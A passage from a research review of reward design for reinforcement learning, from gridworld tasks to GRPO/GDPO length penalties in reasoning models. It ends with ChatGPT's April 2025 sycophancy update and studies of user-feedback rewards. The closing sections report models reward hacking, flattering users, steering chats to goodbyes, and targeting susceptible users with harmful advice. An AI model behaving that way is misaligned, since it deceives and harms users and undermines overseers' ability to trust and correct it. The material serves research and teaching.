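At nine steps, the agent earns almost twice as much by never eating. With the other three numbers unchanged, the reward for being only hungry would have to be below 0.055 to make the trip worthwhile, compared with below 0.685 at three steps. Booth and colleagues found the same pattern in the full task, where this reward passed when the food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed when they were in opposite ones. During the session, the same expert warned that an agent might "accumulate positive rewards at the water", but the submitted reward still gave 0.5 for being there.

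Drinking is useful only as a means to eating. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that rewarding a means even slightly as if it were an end can lead to severely wrong behaviour. This can happen when the agent can't often reach the most rewarding states but can often visit others that are valuable as a means and earn little true reward. Distant food and nearby water fit both conditions.

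A potential-based bonus would avoid the problem by rewarding the agent when its thirst ends and penalising it when thirst returns. The experts couldn't write one because their four numbers depended only on the current state, not the change from the previous one. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to state the task and one to help the algorithm learn, much as Knox and colleagues proposed for driving.

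Hungry Thirsty is one small task, and most designers have more than an hour. But real tasks usually have more components and no agreed measure of success, so errors in the reward may be harder to notice.

### Stating a goal instead

People might make fewer mistakes if they could state the result they want instead of assigning numbers. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested this with people who were mostly new to AI. In one task, participants watched a robot move a suitcase and then specified that behaviour. For a goal, they listed the facts that should be true at the end. For a reward, they scored actions taken while particular facts were true.

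In the first study, with 15 participants and three tasks, 47% of the rewards but only 18% of the goals were correct. Many participants had listed facts in their goals that were true only partway through the task, such as the robot holding the suitcase. In a second version, with only five participants, the videos showed more clearly which facts had stopped being true, and 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards were correct. In a third version, where participants scored facts instead of actions, both figures were 67%.

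Goals were still easier to write. In the first study, participants took an average of 82 seconds to write a goal and 149 to write a reward, and they rated writing goals as less demanding. Another 15 people correctly predicted a robot's behaviour 93% of the time from a goal and 91% of the time from a reward.

These results are compatible with those from Hungry Thirsty. Rani and colleagues used tasks without chance events, in which the robot could not get stuck in a loop, so their participants could not make the mistake that kept agents at the water.

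### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. The designer presumably tested the reward in some environments and found that it worked there, but it may give no useful guidance in situations that never came up.

In their example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The training map has only grass, dirt and the target, but the robot later meets lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the weight the designer wrote is not evidence of what they think of lava.

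The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × true return)

Here the true return is what the robot would earn under the true weights if it followed the written weights in training, and β represents how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that any set of weights is the true one, given the written weights. The robot samples likely sets of weights and chooses the route with the highest worst-case return across them.

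Suppose a route across one square of lava saves three steps, each worth 1 point. If the sampled weights for lava are 0, 5 and −5, the shortcut gains 3, 8 or −2 points compared with the long way. The worst case is a loss, so the robot takes the long way.

In simulations, this robot reliably avoided lava on simple maps where it had a sensor for each type of ground. When it had no lava sensor and had to judge the ground from 50 raw measurements, it also did better than a robot that followed its reward literally. The method was less successful when a program first classified the ground as grass, dirt or target, because the program sometimes mistook lava for the target.

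This caution also makes the robot avoid good things it hasn't seen before, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask the designer instead. They also note that their model of human error is simple and doesn't cover systematic mistakes, which matters for the experts in Hungry Thirsty. If one of them had tested [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1] only with food nearby, the method could have allowed for the reward being unsuitable when food was far away. But if a reward already makes staying at the water the best strategy in training, the method treats that as evidence that the designer wants this behaviour.

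Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, use the same idea to make reward design easier. The designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the program infers the weights that best explain all of them. This avoids the usual cycle in which fixing the reward for one environment breaks it for another.

Thirty people tested the method on grid worlds, and 60 people tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person and a vase. The participants set weights with sliders to reproduce a path they had been shown. Writing a separate reward for each environment took 51% less time on average than writing one reward for all of them. In new environments, the gap between the resulting behaviour's score and the best possible score was also 70% smaller.

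The advantage was smaller in further tests that varied the difficulty. Ratner and colleagues found that separate rewards helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five types of ground. When an environment contained all five, the designer still had to balance them all at once. The participants also had a correct path to copy, which a designer with a new task would not have.

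### Comparing a reward with human preferences

A designer can also check a reward before training by comparing its ranking of whole runs with a person's ranking. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure the agreement with what they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If there are no ties, it is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

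For example, suppose a driving reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above the parked car. A person would probably prefer the parked car. The four options make six pairs, and the person's ranking differs from the reward's on only this one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

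The coefficient uses total returns, so it can reveal the error that most of the Hungry Thirsty experts made. With food nine steps away, the reward [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1] gives a higher return for staying at the water than for fetching food, and a person who wants the agent to eat would rank those runs in the opposite order. However, the coefficient counts every pair equally, so a designer can't tell from a score of 0.67 whether the one disagreement is trivial or concerns a car that crashes on every tenth trip.

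Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards and 12 ranked runs, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw a chart of the rankings as well. The task was easier than designing a reward, since participants who saw the coefficient could choose the reward with the higher value.

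*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, harder test, in which eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated moon landing. Six of them saw the coefficient, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five's rewards. With such small groups, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Tuning was also still slow, averaging 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

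The researchers therefore had a program adjust the weights to match one person's preferences across 148 pairs of runs. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 100% for agents trained on the game's own reward. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the researchers used preferences for timid driving. The program raised the collision penalty weight from 0.5 to 2.4 and cut the overtaking weight from 0.5 to zero. The cars then collided less often and finished further back.

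*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) also fits weights to preferences, but it first helps the designer choose the components. The designer lists the outcomes that matter, and the program searches for the set of measures that uses the fewest resources while covering enough of those outcomes without counting the same thing twice. Each preference between two runs then rules out the weights that contradict it.

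All these methods depend on having enough comparisons. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, had a language model write rewards and used the coefficient to discard poor ones before training. They later found that it needed about 100 preferences to predict which agents would do better. Their main experiments collected at most 40 per search, so the coefficient probably contributed little to the results.

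## Reasoning models rewarded for correct, well-formatted and short answers

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, often at great length, before answering. Developers can train them on questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and programming problems, so the main component of the reward needs no human judge. Many developers also reward a particular format or a short answer. The training algorithm rescales the total reward before using it, which can make a component count for much more or much less than its weight suggests.

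### How scores become a training signal

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained two reasoning models. The first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had a reward with two equally weighted components:

R = R(accuracy) + R(format)

A program compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the known solutions and ran its code for programming problems on test cases. The format component rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek did not use reward models (trained models that score answers in place of a human judge) for these tasks because it had found that they make reward hacking more likely in long training runs.

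The policy wrote 16 answers to each question. An algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then compared each answer with the rest of its group by calculating a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are. If four answers earn 2, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 1, the standard deviation is 0.82 and the advantages are 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22. Training raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. GRPO also limits how much the policy can change in one update.

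Because the formula subtracts the group mean, a component affects the advantages only when answers to the same question differ on it. If all 16 answers have the right format, the format reward adds 1 to every score and leaves the advantages unchanged. A component therefore loses influence as the model learns to satisfy it, even though its weight stays the same.

During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, although the reward had no term for length. They sometimes mixed English and Chinese, which made them hard to read.

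For the second model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a language component to the reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. Reasoning with a quarter of its words in another language would earn 0.75. DeepSeek tested this component on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, which mixed languages more and more during training if the component was left out. Adding it kept the model to one language. The model then performed about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in programming. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer text they can read.

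DeepSeek-R1's final stage of training also used reward models to score helpfulness and safety on general questions. DeepSeek used these reward models only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because training with them for longer led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

### Different totals with the same advantage

Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how much better one answer is than another. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, shows this with two answers and two reward components that are each 0 or 1. Suppose the first answer scores 0 on both components. If the second scores 1 on only one of them, the totals are 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. If it scores 1 on both, the totals are 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of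 1.41. The advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases, so the second answer gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or two.

GDPO normalises each reward component separately and then adds the results. When the second answer earns both rewards, each component gives the first answer −0.71 and the second 0.71, so their totals are −1.41 and 1.41.

| Totals of the two answers | Advantages with GRPO | Advantages with GDPO |
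|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Equal totals | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

GDPO then normalises the sums across all questions in the batch, so that adding more components doesn't make the updates larger. Some training runs failed without this step.

Normalising the total can distort the signal in other ways. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, notes that a component with a large spread can dominate the advantage even if the designer gave the others substantial weight. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that conflicting components can nearly cancel, which leaves a tiny standard deviation to divide by. For example, if a group consists of a long correct answer totalling 1.00 and a short wrong one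 totalling 1.01, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, the same as for totals of 0 and 2.

As a side effect, GDPO changes the relative weight of the components. Suppose a group has two short wrong answers, one long correct answer and one long wrong answer. With equal weights, the first three each total 1, and GRPO gives each an advantage of 0.5. GDPO gives the correct answer 0.63 and the short ones 0.37, because only one answer in the group was correct and two were short. *BalCapRL* (2026), which applies a version of GDPO to image captions, describes giving different advantages to answers with equal totals as a benefit. But if the designer chose the weights deliberately, answers with equal totals are equally good, and GDPO replaces the chosen weighting with one that depends on how rare each kind of success is in the group.

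GDPO also doesn't help when two yes-or-no components conflict completely. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the first two of three answers earn only one reward and the third earns only the other. The normalised components are exact opposites (0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 against −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15), so with equal weights they add up to zero, as with GRPO. Liu and colleagues incorrectly state that GDPO would give these answers non-zero advantages.

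### Results on tool use, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool use, where a model must call the right software tool with the right inputs. The model earned between −3 and 3 points for correctness and 0 or 1 for format. The table shows the results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
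|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With a model twice as large, GDPO's lead over GRPO was 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format. The third row shows a simpler remedy, leaving out the division by the standard deviation. This preserves the difference between totals of 0 and 1 and totals of 0 and 2, but the model never learned the format here, possibly because correctness can vary by six points and format by only one. Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens the format signal in groups where correctness hardly varies. GDPO puts the two components on the same scale in every group, so its advantage may come partly from giving format more influence. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the benefit of preserving larger differences.

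In mathematics, a correct answer earned a reward of 1, and an answer of at most 4,000 tokens earned another 1. The table shows the results on AIME, the hardest of the five test sets.

| Model | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | Answers over 4,000 tokens before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
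| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GRPO and GDPO both made the answers far shorter and lowered accuracy on AIME, though GDPO lowered it less. On the four easier test sets, accuracy usually rose or changed little. GDPO was more accurate than GRPO on all five sets with the smallest model, but outside AIME the results for the two larger models were mixed.

For programming, the reward combined the share of test cases passed with a length component. GDPO passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more test cases than GRPO on four test sets, with answers of similar length. Liu and colleagues then added a third component for code that runs without errors. With this component, the two methods passed about the same share of test cases, but GDPO produced fewer faulty programs and fewer overlong answers. On the Taco test set, adding the component reduced GDPO's share of programs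 with errors from 36.2% to 28.0%, but also reduced its share of test cases passed from 48.4% to 45.1%.

### An easy component can dominate at any weight

In the mathematics experiment, the models reached a nearly perfect length score within the first 100 of 500 training steps, while their correctness score fell. Writing less is much easier to learn than solving competition problems. Liu and colleagues tried to make correctness the priority again by lowering the weight on length while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They then repeated the experiment with a gate, so that an answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME, followed by the share of its answers over 4,000 tokens.

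| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO with gate | GDPO with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

Without the gate, halving the weight had almost no effect on answer length. Even at a quarter of the original weight, fewer than 5% of answers exceeded the limit, compared with 85.6% before training.

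Normalisation explains part of this. On a hard question, every answer in a group may be wrong, so the totals differ only in the length reward. Totals of 0 and 0.25 then give the same GRPO advantages as totals of 0 and 1, so the weight cancels out. GDPO applies the weight after normalising each component, so it doesn't cancel in this way. Yet length dominated with GDPO too, so something else must also contribute.

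With a weight of 0.25 on brevity, the reward favors a short answer on average unless shortening it lowers the chance of being correct by more than 25 percentage points. If the model solves a problem less than a quarter of the time when working at length, it therefore scores higher on average by giving a short wrong answer.

The gate removes the reward for short wrong answers. With GDPO and a weight of 1, it raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% before training, and only 12.3% of answers were too long. Changing the weight also had more effect with the gate. With GRPO, lowering the weight steadily increased the share of answers that were too long. With GDPO, that share jumped at the first reduction and then hardly changed, so the weight still did not give fine control over length.

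A gated reward can still favour brevity over accuracy, so Liu and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that a gate forces the model to maximise the more important component first. If the brevity bonus has a weight of 1, a short correct answer earns 2 and a long correct answer earns 1. A model that is right 55% of the time with long answers and 30% of the time with short ones would then average 0.55 with long answers and 0.60 with short ones. At a weight of 0.25, short answers would average only 0.375, and they would need to be right 44% of the time to match the long ones.

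### Taking a percentage off correct answers

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, combined correctness and length by multiplying them:

reward = correct × (1 − α × f(length))

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The function f takes the difference between an answer's length and the average length of the correct answers to the same question, measured in standard deviations, and converts it into a number between 0 and 1.

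Suppose the correct answers to a question average 2,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 500, and α is 0.2.

| Answer | f(length) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,500 tokens | 0.27 | 0.946 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.50 | 0.900 |
| Correct, 2,500 tokens | 0.73 | 0.854 |
| Wrong, any length | – | 0 |

A correct answer always earns at least 1 − α, or 0.8 here, so it scores higher than any wrong answer. As with the gate, the model may still trade accuracy for brevity. If the average and the spread stay the same, cutting answers from 2,500 to 1,500 tokens raises the expected reward as long as the success rate falls by less than about 10% of its value. Arora and Zanette prove that the penalty leaves accuracy unchanged at the optimum, but they assume a model that can learn to answer every question correctly every time, and such a model doesn't have to give up accuracy for brevity.

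Two versions of DeepSeek-R1 were trained on 3,200 problems for only 100 steps. With α, the strength of the length penalty, set to 0.1, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers on MATH, a standard test set, shortened from about 4,000 to 2,800 tokens, and accuracy fell by one point. With α at 0.2, its answers on AIME shortened from about 14,000 to 9,000 tokens, and accuracy fell by two points. The reductions were largest on easy problems. Compared with the same training without a penalty, an α of 0.2 reduced token use by 77% on grade-school problems and 22% on AIME. At 0.4, answers shortened very quickly and accuracy fell more.

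These results depended on leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Arora and Zanette consider a question that the model always answers correctly, with rewards spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12. The shortest answer, with a reward of 1, then has the advantage

(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73

The α cancels out, so the pressure to shorten these answers would be the same whether it was set to 0.4 or 0.004. When the researchers trained a model with the division, its answers shortened rapidly and its accuracy fell sharply. They therefore subtracted the average reward of the other answers in the group, without the division.

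Leaving out the division helped here but ruined the format in Liu and colleagues' tool-use experiment. Arora and Zanette wanted their length penalty to stay small, and the division made it large. In the tool-use reward, the format component was already small next to correctness, and the model may have needed the division to learn the format. Designers therefore can't judge a weight without knowing how the algorithm normalises the reward.

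*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) argues that comparing lengths within each question hides how long the answers actually are. An answer one standard deviation above average gets the same penalty whether that means 50 extra tokens or 5,000. The paper instead uses the factor 1 + α/length^γ, which mostly rewards shortening answers that are already short. For example, if α is 100 and γ is 1, cutting an answer from 1,000 to 500 tokens raises the factor from 1.1 to 1.2, while cutting one from 10,000 to 9,500 raises it by only 0.0005.

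### How short is too short

Shorter answers don't always reduce accuracy. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models many times with different length penalties. As answers grew longer, accuracy often rose to a peak and then levelled off or fell. On AIME, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens, while the version trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. The pattern also appeared in programming. It was weaker for Qwen3-1.7B, where training without a penalty did as well as the best penalty or slightly better.

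To find out why, Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and looked at the most common one. This answer was correct more often as the reasoning grew longer, even where the accuracy of single answers had stopped improving. Longer reasoning improved the most common answer but made the other answers more varied. The best length therefore depends on whether people take a single answer, for which moderate reasoning may be best, or a majority vote, which may benefit from longer reasoning.

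The penalty behind the 24.7% result multiplies an answer's length by the share of the group's answers that were correct, so answers to easier questions lose more per token. In a group of eight, the penalty per token is eight times as large when all the answers are correct as when only one is. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) also strengthens its penalty as more answers in the group are correct. It also gives −1 to answers that exceed the maximum length and 0 to wrong answers, so a model about to reach the limit does better to guess than to keep working.

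Simply rewarding short answers can greatly reduce accuracy. When Singh, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in an early experiment for *Think Right*, both length and accuracy fell drastically. They changed the reward so that only correct answers earned anything for length, and compared each answer with answers to problems of similar difficulty. They also softened the penalty for answers slightly longer than the median. Separately from the reward, the method removed reasoning steps that received little of the model's attention, and trained the model on both the full and shortened versions.

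With this method, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on four tests rose from 39.8% to 48.2%, and its average answer length fell from 7,600 to 4,800 tokens. An earlier compression method, LC-R1, cut the length to 1,900 tokens but reduced accuracy to 27.2%. Part of Singh and colleagues' accuracy gain probably comes from their limit of 10,000 tokens per answer, because the original model averaged 9,200 tokens on AIME and must often have reached the limit before finishing.

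Answers can also become too short when the reward doesn't include length. In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) trained models at Zoom to answer questions about images. The accuracy reward improved during training, but the answers became steadily shorter and were often incomplete. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer under a reward that also left out length, so the reward formula alone doesn't determine whether answers get longer or shorter.

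Their remedy penalises a wrong answer only if it is shorter than the shortest correct answer in its group. If the shortest correct answer has 120 tokens, a wrong answer of 80 is penalised for the missing 40, up to a set maximum. A wrong answer of 150 tokens receives no penalty, nor does a correct answer of any length. This stabilised answer length without rewarding answers simply for being long.

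### Adaptive weights and credit for single tokens

Several methods from 2026 adjust the weights automatically. In *When Rewards Disagree*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer questions about videos using rewards for format, accuracy and length. A weak length penalty led to redundant descriptions, while a strong one made the model leave out important evidence before it had learned to answer accurately. Their method recalculates the weights for each group of answers from the correlations between the rewards. Rewards that rise and fall together share their weight, and a reward that conflicts with the others gets more. For example, if format and accuracy are perfectly correlated within a group and length is unrelated to either, format and accuracy share half the weight and length gets the other half.

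The resulting models used 13% to 39% fewer tokens than models with carefully tuned fixed weights, at similar accuracy. The method saves the designer a long search for weights, but the designer no longer chooses how much accuracy to give up for shorter answers. That trade-off now depends on how the reward components happen to vary in each group.

Other adaptive methods have had mixed results. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, tested one called SAW on top of GDPO, using models that translated questions into database queries. SAW lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 67.3% to 65.9% and raised the larger one's from 71.6% to 72.2%. *CorrGRPO* (2026) uses correlations to correct the normalisation and can be combined with GDPO, but the paper doesn't claim that this always helps.

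Zhai and colleagues' own method addresses a different weakness in GRPO and GDPO, which give every token in an answer the same advantage even though a reward often depends on only a few of them. If a database query is well formed but selects one wrong column, the format reward reinforces the whole query, including the wrong column, and the penalty for the wrong result also discourages the correct parts.

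The method finds the relevant tokens by running the model over its own answer twice for each reward. One run includes the information used to check that reward, such as the correct query or an error message, and the other leaves it out. The reward probably depends on the tokens whose predicted probabilities change most. The method then distributes half of the advantage in proportion to each token's relevance and spreads the rest evenly. A token three times as relevant as average gets twice the usual advantage, and an irrelevant token gets half.

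Compared with GDPO, this raised average accuracy on database queries from 67.3% to 68.6% for the smaller model and from 71.6% to 73.2% for the larger. When Zhai and colleagues randomly shuffled the token weights within each answer, the larger model's gain disappeared, so it mattered which tokens got the credit. The improvement was greater on IFBench, an instruction-following test, after training with 5 to 13 rewards per question. In tool use, with only two rewards, final accuracy was close to GDPO's, but after ten training steps the model used the correct format in 97% of cases, compared with 2% for GDPO. Each training step took 10% to 20% longer.

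The method would still apply a length reward evenly to the whole answer, because every token contributes equally to length. Zhai and colleagues warn that more efficient training on checkable rewards makes it easier to optimise a reward that measures the wrong thing.

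## Two reward signals that changed ChatGPT in unintended ways

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but not advice about a quarrel or a business plan. To train a chatbot on such conversations, developers need other measures of quality, such as whether users like the answers. OpenAI has described two cases in which a reward based on such a measure changed ChatGPT in a way nobody intended. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, caused it to flatter users. From late 2025, newer models mentioned goblins more and more often.

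### A new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Sycophancy in language models means flattery and unwarranted agreement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT's models on rewards from many sources. The rewards cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models.

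The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, and used fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A component can lose influence in this way even if its own weight stays the same. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. User ratings would score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the designer adds the ratings with a weight of 0.3, the frank answer still wins, by 0.95 to 0.87. If another change then adds 0.1 to the flattering answer's score, that answer wins by 0.97 to 0.95. Neither change alone would have reversed the order, so separate tests of each could have missed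 the problem.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

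The rollback did not remove sycophancy altogether. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called the restored version, from late March, too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back each day.

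OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage. The new reward was also based on thumbs ratings, so training and testing relied on much the same proxy. A model that learns to please users by flattering them will score better on a test of whether users are pleased.

People who tested the model by hand came closer to finding the fault. OpenAI says some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the good user results, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results are good.

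It is still unknown how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it has published neither the weights of the reward signals nor a test that removes one signal at a time. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Employees told the Times that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. These explanations are compatible, but none separates the effect of the ratings from that of memory or the other changes.

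### Experiments with user feedback as a reward

The closest published experiment is Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict the heart emoji, or "Love" reaction, which users of Meta's chatbot leave on about one answer in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and only the weight on Love differed. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

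| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The models trained on the Love signal therefore learned to steer conversations toward an end. They asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the model with the highest weight on Love sometimes said goodbye in every message. The gain at a weight of 0.1 is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 18.7%.

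Han and colleagues measured tone and reward hacking but not sycophancy. However, their Love reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals, so it offered little protection against false answers that please the user. For future work, they suggest counting the Love score only when the helpfulness score is high.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences increases agreement with users' mistakes. They analyse an idealised form of training that maximises reward while keeping the policy close to the original model. The result is

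new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and agreeing answers earn 1 point more than corrections. With β = 1, the odds of agreeing rise from 0.2 : 0.8 to 0.54 : 0.8, so the model agrees 40% of the time. With β = 2, it agrees 65% of the time. If corrections earned the extra point instead, the same training would reduce agreement.

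Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake than to answers that correct it. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer, and for each one they generated 64 answers of each kind. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the others.

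They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person may believe a mistake in the prompt. ChatGPT users give thumbs ratings to answers to their own prompts, but nobody has yet tested the conjecture by training on both prompt writers' ratings and other people's.

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), provides some indirect evidence. In three collections of human choices between answers, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but the differences were only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and they were often largest where the user was right. But on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, the difference was 23.4 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Community Alignment,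 a collection designed to study diverse values, it was −2.3 points for the same kind of claim. That fits the conjecture, though the collections also differ in their raters, questions and instructions.

The same researchers trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge, using rubrics that either emphasised a value such as supportiveness or favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models trained with emphasised values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of answers, compared with 36.9% for models trained with the opposite rubrics. The 3-point difference is modest, given that the researchers had picked 20 values likely to encourage sycophancy. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

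Information about the user made a bigger difference, without any training. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points (range 0.3 to 21.4). OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. The profiles were synthetic, so the effect may be larger or smaller in ordinary use.

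Training on feedback from simulated users has produced far worse behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs ratings from a language model playing the user. In conversations resembling therapy, the trained models encouraged violence and drug use when the simulated user would reward it. Even when only 2% of users gave such ratings, the models learned to recognise those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Scores on standard sycophancy tests often changed little or not at all. An A/B test that averages over all users could miss the same pattern, although simulated ratings can't show how common it would be among real people.

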